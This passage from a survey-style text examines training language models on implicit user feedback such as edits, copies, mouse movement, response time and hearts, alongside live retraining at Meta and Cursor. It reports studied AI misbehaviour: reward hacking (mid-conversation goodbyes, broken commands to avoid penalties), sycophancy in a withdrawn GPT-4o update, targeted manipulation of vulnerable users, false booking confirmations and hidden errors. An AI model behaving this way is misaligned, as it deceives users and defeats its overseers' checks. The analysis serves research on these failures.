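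*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that uses edits to infer a written description of the user's preferences, without changing the model's weights. For each new request, the system finds up to five of the most similar earlier requests and retrieves the descriptions stored with them. A language model merges these into one description, which goes into the prompt. The user can then edit the answer. If the edit is larger than a threshold, the language model writes a new description to explain it, such as "bullet points, brief". Otherwise, the system assumes the description it used was right and keeps it, even if the user was just too busy to edit.

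The researchers tested this over 200 rounds with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for movie reviews. The researchers measured each edit by its Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace. Compared with no learning, the total edit distance fell by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The total for summaries was still about 33,000 tokens, against 6,600 when the model was given the true preferences.

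Edits, like critiques, don't show how widely the preference behind them applies. Inferring one description of a user's preferences and applying it to all documents made summaries worse than not learning from the edits.

People took part only in a small follow-up, in which three of them edited a mix of 20 summaries. They left unchanged 60% of the system's summaries and 77% of those written with the true preferences. Gao and colleagues told them which preferences to apply, so the follow-up tested the summaries rather than how people edit for themselves.

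Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much a fault matters. If the user deletes 40 of the summary's 100 tokens, the edit distance is 40. Correcting the wrong figure might give a distance of 2. By this measure, the extra length is twenty times as serious as an error that could embarrass the manager.

### Three ways to train on an edit

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that one edit can provide three kinds of training data. The table shows all three for a user who cuts the summary to three sentences and leaves the wrong figure in.

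| Use of the edit | What the model learns about length | What it learns about the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target text: imitate the edited version | Write three sentences | Write the wrong figure |
| Preference pair: prefer the edited version to the original | Three sentences are better than five | Almost nothing, because both versions contain it |
| Cost: predict how much the user will edit | Long summaries need more editing | Nothing, because the user didn't change it |

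Imitation works best if the edited text is close to ideal, while a preference pair only requires the edit to be an improvement. To test this difference, Misra and colleagues simulated thorough users, who fixed everything they disliked, and partial users, who fixed only some of it. They trained models on each group's edits, then measured how much a thorough user would still change, as a share of the answer's length.

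| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With partial edits, imitation barely improved the summaries, and training on preference pairs with DPO did better on both tasks. With thorough edits, neither method was consistently better. DPO made summaries worse than no training did, perhaps partly because the trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers analyzed training on costs mathematically but did not test it because it was hard to implement.

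Their mathematical analysis assumes that a user has some chance of editing any answer into the best one. That assumption is reasonable for length, since a user who dislikes long summaries will eventually shorten one, but it fails for a wrong figure that the user hasn't noticed and so won't correct.

### Accepting a suggestion

Code editors often suggest the next few lines, which the programmer can accept by pressing one key. Cursor, a code editor, uses acceptance to train a model in production. But acceptance doesn't always mean approval, because programmers also accept suggestions they know are wrong when fixing them is faster than typing the code. If the code would take 20 seconds to type, a suggestion that takes one second to accept and eight seconds to fix still saves 11 seconds. The log does not distinguish this from accepting a correct suggestion.

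A programmer who accepts a flawed suggestion because the code would take a long time to type would reject it if typing the code took only five seconds. Acceptance therefore depends on the alternative as well as the suggestion. A model developer who is mistaken about the alternative will draw the wrong conclusion from the programmer's choice, as with any mistake about the options a person was choosing between.

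Developers can learn more by checking whether the accepted code is still there a few minutes later. If the programmer has changed it, the edit shows what was wrong. If the code is unchanged, it may be correct or contain a bug that the programmer missed. If the user accepts the five-sentence summary and then shortens it without correcting the wrong figure, the log records only the problem with length.

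### Copying an answer

When a user copies an answer, they probably found it useful. It is harder to interpret a user who doesn't copy. In their paper on implicit feedback, Wang and colleagues describe a copy as the product of two things:

copied = liked × acts on it

Each term is 0 or 1, and both must be 1 for a user to copy a response. People often copy a good answer to a factual question into their notes, but they rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they like it.

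Suppose users like half of all answers. They copy 80% of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the conversational replies they like. If a user doesn't copy a factual answer, the probability that they liked it is

0.5 · (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.5 · 0.8) = 0.17

For a conversational reply, the same calculation gives 0.49. Not copying is fairly strong evidence against the factual answer but almost none against the conversational reply. A developer who labels every uncopied response as bad would teach the model that conversational replies are worse than factual answers.

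Wang and colleagues train two predictors together, one for whether the user liked the answer and one for whether this kind of answer prompts people to act. The predictors' outputs determine how much each uncopied answer counts as liked and how much as disliked. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, the method explained 52% of the variation in users' preferences, compared with 15% when every uncopied answer counted as disliked. However, the researchers simulated the copying by randomly hiding some of the positive explicit ratings. When 90% of liked answers led to a copy, the gap shrank to about 10 percentage points.

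Copying data alone can't separate the two predictors. If users copy 20% of a certain kind of answer, they might like 25% of those answers and copy 80% of the ones they like, or like 80% and copy 25% of the ones they like. Both explanations fit the log equally well. The paper's proof that its method is unbiased assumes that the estimated proportions are correct. A developer could check these estimates by asking a small sample of users whether they liked answers they didn't copy.

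The method also assumes that everyone who copies an answer likes it. But the user in the running example might paste the summary into an email and shorten it there, where the chat software can't record the edit.

### Mouse movement and gaze

Users who neither edit nor copy an answer still move their mouse and eyes as they read it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* tested whether these movements reveal which answer a person prefers. The 59 crowd workers in the final dataset picked Wikipedia topics that they were likely to have heard of but not to know well. They asked a language model at least three questions about each topic and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. In 641 of the dataset's 1,336 tasks, workers saw one answer at a time, and in the other 695 they saw answers from two different models side by side.

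The website recorded the position of the mouse and the webcam's estimate of the worker's gaze about ten times a second. Workers had to rate answers on a five-point scale and state which one they preferred before they could ask the next question. The researchers tried to predict these stated preferences from the recordings.

For the side-by-side answers, the researchers summarized each recording in features such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest point reached. They gave these features to a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. People tended to read further into answers they liked. The table shows how often each predictor identified the preferred answer. The last column shows the average gain, on a ten-point scale, from training eight small language models on each predictor's predictions with a variant of DPO. GPT-4.1 mini judged the results.

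| Source of the predictions | Accuracy | Gain after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated preferences | – | 0.11 |

The text-based predictor did little better than guessing, probably because all the answers came from capable models and rarely had faults that a newcomer to the topic would notice. The most accurate predictor did not produce the largest gain. Adding gaze to the mouse data raised accuracy slightly but nearly halved the gain, which the researchers attribute to noise in the gaze data.

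The 64% is probably too high because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using the whole dataset, including the test examples. With all the features, accuracy was 61%, still higher than with the text alone.

It is also strange that mouse-based predictions of people's preferences worked better in training than the preferences themselves. The paper attributes this to the confidence levels that came with the predictions but not with the workers' stated preferences, which let training emphasize the clearest cases. But the gaze-based predictions also came with confidence levels, and they gained only 0.11. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

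Mouse movement is most informative for long answers. On the study's website, a long answer overflowed its text box, so workers had to move the mouse there to scroll, and its position closely followed that of their eyes. They could read a short answer with the mouse resting elsewhere, and for those answers the random forest relied much more on gaze. After training on the mouse-based predictions, the gain was 0.22 for short answers, 0.39 for medium ones and 0.43 for long ones. The five-sentence summary would probably fit on the screen, so mouse movement might provide little information about it, and people reading on a phone would produce no mouse data.

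The workers differed from ordinary users in ways that could affect the results. They were paid to read and judge the answers, and they knew the website was recording them. A user who needs a summary for a manager might stop reading once they find what they need, so reading less could mean the answer was good. The sample was also small, and 27 people completed 80% of the tasks collected before the researchers removed unreliable workers.

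A predictor like this can't replace an ordinary reward model, because it can't score a new answer until somebody has read it. It also can't directly detect the wrong figure. A long pause over the number might mean that the user was checking it, but a user who doesn't suspect an error will read past it without pausing.

### Response time

The time a person takes to choose between two answers may show how strongly they prefer one. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a threshold for one of them. The evidence builds up faster when one option is much better. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version with these formulas, where r is the difference in value and the threshold is 1:

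chance of choosing the better answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−2r))

average time = tanh(r) / r

The first is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference doubled. In the second, tanh(r) rises from 0 and levels off at 1.

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better answer | Average time (arbitrary units) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 0.17 |

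Choices barely distinguish a difference of 3 from a difference of 6, but the average response time at 6 is half that at 3. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise found that response times add information to choices when preferences are strong. Response times could therefore help measure large differences.

Response times could also help when people disagree. In the earlier example, 20% of users needed a detailed summary, and it was hard to tell from comparisons whether they would lose 2 points or 10 with a short one. Under the drift-diffusion model, users who would lose 10 points choose much faster. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and times together can recover the average preference of a mixed group, even if each person is anonymous and chooses only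 once. The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses the drift-diffusion model, to show that response times can help a reward model adapt to new people when choices alone can't.

Sawarni and colleagues used synthetic and partly synthetic data, including an image-preference task, and Echenique and colleagues used simulations and choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later. None of this evidence comes from people reading language models' answers. Kaufmann and colleagues tried the idea on real comparisons of text with ResponseRank, a method that assumes only that faster choices reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons. They grouped comparisons by annotator and text length, because some people work faster than others and long texts take longer to read. In simulations,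 ResponseRank matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with only 61–83% as much data. On the real data, response time was not a useful signal. The researchers suggest this was because the recorded time included other tasks, such as explaining the choice.

Simpler annotation might give better results, but quick choices would still be hard to interpret. A quick choice, like a consistent one, can mean that a difference was obvious rather than important. It can also mean that the person didn't read the answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes giving more weight to choices made after longer thought, which conflicts with the drift-diffusion approach. If a user picks the three-sentence summary in two seconds, the drift-diffusion approach treats the choice as a strong preference, while the paper's proposal treats it as careless.

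Both could be right about different qualities. Two seconds is enough to see which summary is shorter but not to check a figure against the report. A developer could therefore use response time to estimate what the user had time to notice, and avoid treating a two-second choice as evidence about accuracy.

### Signals that people don't know they give

Users can decide not to rate a response with a thumbs up or down, but they can hardly use a chatbot without scrolling or taking time over a choice. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* warns that its results might encourage companies to track mouse or even eye movements without users' consent. The workers in the study had agreed to the recording, and the researchers kept no video and anonymized the workers' identities before releasing the data.

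Interpreting users' actions more accurately can require tracking users more closely. Echenique and colleagues present response time as a signal that needs no information about who is choosing, but this assumes that everyone has the same threshold. A developer who wants to correct for some people being slower than others, as Kaufmann and colleagues did, has to link many choices to the same person.

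Edits raise a different problem because they contain the user's own words, including any private details they added. Gao and colleagues' system stores a description of the user's preference and a numerical representation of each request instead of the full text. The user could read the description and correct it. It would be much harder to let people inspect and correct what a random forest infers from their mouse movements.

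Telling people about the tracking would let them refuse, but it could also change the signal. Someone who knows that a slow choice will count as a weak preference might start choosing faster.

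## Stored labels and live feedback loops

When developers train on live signals, the model's answers influence the reactions it will learn from next. If a model starts writing shorter summaries, it will get different complaints and may attract different users. Stored labels can't change in response to the model. The table compares the two arrangements.

| | Stored labels | Live signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
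| Who chooses the prompt | The developer, often from old logs | The user |
| Whose answer the person judges | Usually an earlier model's | The current model's |
| Who judges | Usually a paid rater with instructions | The user, if they react at all |
| When the judgment arrives | Often weeks or months before training | Often minutes or hours before the next update |
| Whether the model can influence the next signal | No, because the dataset is finished | Yes, through what it tells users |

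A paid rater who checked the five-sentence summary against the report could flag both its length and its wrong figure, though months might pass before anyone trained on that label. A user's complaint about the length could change a live system the same day, but it wouldn't correct the figure, because the user hasn't noticed that error.

Many systems fall between stored labels and live feedback. Ye and Benton, for example, updated their reward model periodically, and the exact interval had little effect on the results. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower cycle at Meta for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators judged answers in recent conversations, and Meta used their judgments to train the next version. Meta released eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025.

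### Why stored labels go stale

Stored labels describe answers that an earlier model wrote. Suppose a developer trains a model on comparisons between five-sentence and three-sentence summaries, and the model learns to write three sentences nearly every time. The old comparisons don't show which of two three-sentence summaries is better. They also contain no examples of new faults, such as cramming five sentences' worth of material into three long ones.

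Reweighting the old data can correct for some of this. Suppose the old model wrote five-sentence summaries 80% of the time and three-sentence summaries 20% of the time, while the new model writes them 10% and 90% of the time. Each five-sentence summary in the log should then count 0.1/0.8, or 0.125 times, and each three-sentence summary 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 times. The weighted average estimates how users would react to the new model. But the estimate is noisy because it relies heavily on the few three-sentence summaries in the log, and it can't cover kinds of summaries the old model never wrote.

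The same problem led Cursor to retrain its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, several times a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains that the training relies on the policy gradient theorem:

gradient of average reward = average of R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here, s is the state of the code, a is a suggestion, R(s, a) is the reward it received, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the weights to make the suggestion more probable. The average must use suggestions from the model being trained. After each update, the logged suggestions come from the previous model, so Cursor releases the updated model to collect new suggestions. In 2025, this took one and a half to two hours.

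Meta's labels lost much of their value within a month. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on all the annotators' comparisons up to a given date, then tested how often it predicted the annotators' choices in each batch, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Trained on labels up to | September 23 batch | October 18 batch | November 18 batch | December 29 batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
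| September 23, 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 18, 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 18, 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 29, 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did well on the batches it had trained on and much worse on later ones. The product was changing too, so changes in the chat model may explain only part of the drop. The last row shows that one reward model could fit all four batches at once, so the old labels were still valid, but they didn't cover what people would be comparing a month later.

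The age of the prompts also matters. In an A/B test, Nie and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of two copies of a model, one trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from older versions. The first copy had 10.6% higher engagement depth, which measures how much people use the characters if they use them at all, but not whether they benefit.

### What a fixed dataset makes possible

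With stored labels, a developer can train the raters, check their work and have several of them judge the same answer. A live user usually judges an answer once, for their own purposes, and nobody else sees it in the same situation.

Meta's researchers tested the value of repeated judgments by having three annotators compare each pair of answers. They trained some reward models only on pairs where all three agreed, and others on one randomly chosen label per pair. The two kinds did about equally well, so the extra labels were needed only for testing. On test pairs with unanimous labels, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. On randomly chosen single labels, the same models scored 59–60%, barely better than the 59.0% before training, because noise in the labels hid the improvement. Nie and colleagues add that factual tasks may need stricter agreement than judgments of how engaging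 a character is.

A fixed dataset also makes experiments repeatable. A developer can train two models on the same labels with different methods and attribute any difference in results to the method. In a live system, each method produces a different model, which gets different reactions, so the data differ as well.

### Who presses the button

Volunteered feedback comes disproportionately from people with strong feelings. In an invented example, 100,000 users get a plain summary and another 100,000 get a chatty one that compliments them on their report. Delighted users press a heart 2% of the time, mildly satisfied users 0.1% of the time, and dissatisfied users never.

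| | Plain summary | Chatty summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delighted users | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Mildly satisfied users | 80,000 | 35,000 |
| Dissatisfied users | 15,000 | 50,000 |
| Hearts from delighted users | 100 | 300 |
| Hearts from mildly satisfied users | 80 | 35 |
| Total hearts | 180 | 335 |

The plain summary satisfies 85% of its users and the chatty one only 50%, but the chatty one gets 86% more hearts. Collecting more hearts wouldn't help, because the ratio would stay the same. If the developer treats a missing heart as disapproval, they will also count 84,820 satisfied users of the plain summary as unhappy with it.

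The developer can't correct this from the log, because a heart doesn't show whether the person who pressed it was delighted or mildly satisfied. The developer could instead ask a random sample of users whether the summary was good enough. If most of them replied honestly, the plain summary would win.

Nie and colleagues at Meta found several such distortions when they trained models to predict users' reactions to the characters. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but reacted to the final answer, so the model predicting these reactions favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. The share of positive reactions varied so much between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could predict reactions by recognizing the activity instead of judging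 the answer. For these reasons, the researchers concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning and used them only to help choose among candidate answers for supervised training.

### Hearts at Meta

Another team at Meta, Han and colleagues, did use such a prediction as a reward. People could add hearts to answers from the Meta AI chatbot, but only about 0.1% of answers got one. The team collected a million conversations, in which they raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a classifier to predict whether an answer would get a heart. The hearts were therefore stored labels from volunteers, and a later A/B test completed one cycle of a live feedback loop.

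Before training a chat model on the classifier's predictions, the team checked them against past A/B tests. For ten earlier versions of the chat model, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. This is good evidence that the classifier could forecast hearts for ordinary models. But none of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, so the team couldn't tell from this check what would happen once a model exploited the classifier's errors.

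The researchers then trained three models on a combination of rewards. All three models had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both scored by reward models trained on annotators' preferences. The models differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts in live use | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
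| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Each model answered at least a million prompts in the A/B test, but hearts were so rare that the smaller gain is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 19%, compared with 19% to 37% for the larger gain.

Helpfulness and safety both got worse, although the paper's introduction describes them as maintained. Han and colleagues report the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. A drop of 0.25 is easier to interpret as a gap between two answers' scores, for which the formula predicts that an annotator would prefer the better answer 56% of the time.

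People often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest weight on hearts hacked this reward by saying goodbye in the middle of conversations. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Hearts would also have been poor feedback for fixing the summary. The researchers found that their classifier was bad at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and considered it useful mainly for tone and style. Its scores were also only weakly correlated with answer length (0.10). A cheerful closing line could have raised the summary's score more than cutting two sentences or correcting the figure.

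### Cursor's retraining every few hours

Cursor's systems come much closer to continuous live training. For the Tab model, Jain gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. After training, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if both models had the same number of opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones.

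Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In a company post from March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current model, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no serious decline.

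In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error. The first two gains are small, but they were measured while people did their own work, and the short cycle allows many chances to add to them.

The developers also describe two reward hacks:

- Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command. On tasks it was likely to fail, the agent learned to issue broken commands, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.
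- Part of the reward depended on the quality of the agent's edits, and the agent learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

The second hack is the reverse of Meta's problem with thumbs. Meta's users seldom rewarded clarifying questions, so the predictions favored answers. Cursor's model could ask questions freely because the formula never penalized them. Neither signal measured whether a question was worth asking.

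Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but is also more likely to be caught, because real users want to get things done and will object. User objections should expose only the faults that users notice. A user can see that an agent keeps asking questions, for example, although Cursor's own monitoring caught that problem.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

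In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Sycophancy means telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user-reported examples, including one in which the model praised a person who said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls.

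OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and included changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have caused the sycophancy. The company believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers.

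OpenAI's post doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI could have isolated their effect by training the same update without them, but the post doesn't report such a test. Georgetown Law is more definite and attributes the failure to putting heavier weight on user satisfaction.

OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't stop the update. The release process had no test for sycophancy, and the other automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in A/B tests seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. The A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they were likely to miss any fault that users reward, which is also the kind of fault that training on thumbs ratings can cause.

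Real use exposed the problem quickly. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and had decided by April 27 that the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. Afterward, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with personality and other behavior as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI hadn't published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

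### Models that learn which users to please

The GPT-4o update affected users in general, so many noticed. A model that treated only a few users badly would be harder to catch. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how live training could produce such a model. They used language models to simulate users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this feedback with repeated rounds of KTO.

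In one setting, simulated users told the model they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

Training favors encouraging only the vulnerable users because this earns a slightly higher average reward. Suppose 98% of users give +1 to sensible advice and −1 to encouragement, and the other 2% do the reverse. Giving everyone sensible advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02, or 0.96, while encouraging only the 2% earns 1.00. A model can gain the difference if users' messages reveal which group they belong to. In the main experiment, the vulnerable users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the researchers removed that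 hint.

In another setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the error. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. Adding conventional safety data didn't solve the problem either, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. The added data did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

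Paid annotators are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. This protection is weaker when annotators chat with the model themselves, as Meta's annotators did for part of their work.

These results are from 2024, with small models and simulated users, so they show that targeting can happen but not how often it happens in real products. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested manipulation on people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, in experiments about public policy, finance and health. It measured separately how often a model tried to manipulate participants and whether the model changed their beliefs or behavior. Tests like these address manipulation more directly than the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks that missed the targeting in 2024, but a test with ordinary participants could still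 miss a model that targets one user in fifty.

A live loop can also go wrong without any targeting. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) ran small models for up to a simulated year. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one experiment, the judge was a separate model that read the simulated user's reaction. When users gave up and made a polite remark, the judge wrongly classified it as approval, and three of the five runs collapsed after the first night.

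A better judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this judge, for two weeks, four of five runs on shopping tasks stayed close to runs trained on the true outcomes. By day 60, they had declined to the level of models that judged their own work. The accepted attempts were still good, but there were too few of them.

Reading users' reactions accurately wasn't enough when users couldn't see whether the model had completed the task. On one benchmark, the simulated customer saw only the conversation and not the database behind it. The judge read the customer's reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. The user with the wrong figure can't see the failure either, and each night of training on such thanks would teach the model to repeat this kind of mistake.

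### Checks from outside the loop

The main argument for live training is that nothing else fully represents a product's users. Jackson and colleagues point out that the computer an agent works on is far easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. Users' reactions also cost little to collect, relate to tasks people care about, and reflect the current model. If many users suddenly complain that summaries are too long, a system like Cursor's could respond the same day, while a paid workforce would first need new prompts and instructions.

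The case against live training is strongest when users can't judge the result or when their messages reveal how to please them. More frequent updates don't solve either problem and can make both worse, because a model that has learned to exploit a weakness produces more of the data that rewards doing so.

The most useful safeguards therefore use something other than the reactions that the reward is based on. Meta's character team had one reward model trained on conversations with the public and another trained on internal conversations. For the 12th version of the chat model, the public-data model scored the new answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but the internal-data model did so only 43.7% of the time. Meta released the version anyway, and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two models' win rates as a warning, along with any win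 rate above 65%. Three later versions that stayed within that limit improved engagement again, though this isn't enough to show that 65% is the right limit.

Kongsilp's judges add another kind of protection because their weights stay frozen, so the model can't change how they judge it. But the model can still change what users say, which is the only evidence the judges have.

Developers also have to check the conversations they train on. Meta's team removed emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so that adding emojis couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the language model copied the style of earlier turns in the logged conversations. One version's style can therefore pass to the next through the prompts, even if the reward doesn't favor it.

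A developer who trains on live reactions to summaries could apply the same principle by having paid raters check a random sample against the original reports each week. The sample could be small, because it would serve to measure how often the figures are wrong. The developer could delay an update if the error rate and users' approval both rose.

Live signals may become more informative as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return to an agent only every few hours, or less often, and to judge finished work instead of single edits. Their feedback would then reflect more of the outcome. In the summary example, it might include the manager's discovery of the wrong figure, if the user came back to report it.

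## Why people approve of answers that do not serve them

When a user reports that their manager found a wrong figure in a summary, the feedback is valuable because the user has learned something since first reading it. Most feedback arrives before the user learns anything new. A rating, a thank-you or a copied answer reflects what the person saw, believed and felt at the time. People can approve of an answer that doesn't serve them because they can't see a fault in it, because they like an answer that is bad for them, or because they want different things at different times. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others.

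### Errors that people cannot see

Training can make oversights like the one about the wrong figure more common, because a model can earn approval by being right or by making its errors harder to notice.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happens. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs. Evaluators judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments, so they had a reason to check.

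| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

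Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns are comparable because they cover only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

The evaluators were still trying. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. But the wrong answers had become more persuasive. The question-answering model's arguments were more consistent, and its made-up evidence, including statistics, was more believable. The programming model's code was harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of those tests.

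The programming result is less direct, because no human judgments went into the reward. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people. They also trained models on true correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The models were small, and current ones make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but the same incentive exists wherever people approve of answers with mistakes they can't see.

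### Seeing only part of what happened

More time doesn't help people judge an answer if they can't see the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an assistant that fails to install some software and can hide the error message. A user who sees a log with no errors can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install the software or tried and hid the failure.

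Suppose the user values an untouched computer at 0, a failure with a visible error at −5, and a hidden failure at −6 because it is harder to fix. If the user thinks there is a 10% chance that a clean log hides a failure, they value the clean log at

0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · (−6) = −0.6

and prefer it to the honest log at −5. Training on that preference teaches the assistant to hide errors, although the hidden failure is really worth −6. The user would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above 83% before hiding it stopped paying.

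In general, the learner ends up with a score for what the person believes happened, averaged over the possibilities. Lang and colleagues prove that, if events fully determine what the person sees, a policy that maximizes this score but isn't actually the best must show "deceptive inflation", "overjustification", or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy appears to do better than it does. In overjustification, it gives up some actual performance to make a good impression. For instance, a model might fill a short summary with page references to reassure the user, making it too long for the manager.

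A developer who knows what the evaluator believes can correct for some of this, and modeling those beliefs improved the result in small experiments. But the feedback is sometimes so ambiguous that even the best guess can be arbitrarily bad. It is also hard to know what a user believes about a report they haven't reread.

More recent studies suggest that people keep relying on appearances. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators treated dense answers with many references as better, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible. Asking people how sure they are may not help. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people were about equally confident in their judgments of arguments whether or not the arguments contained a fallacy. In the experiment with questions about long passages, training also led evaluators to approve more wrong answers with complete confidence.

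### Harmful answers that people rate highly

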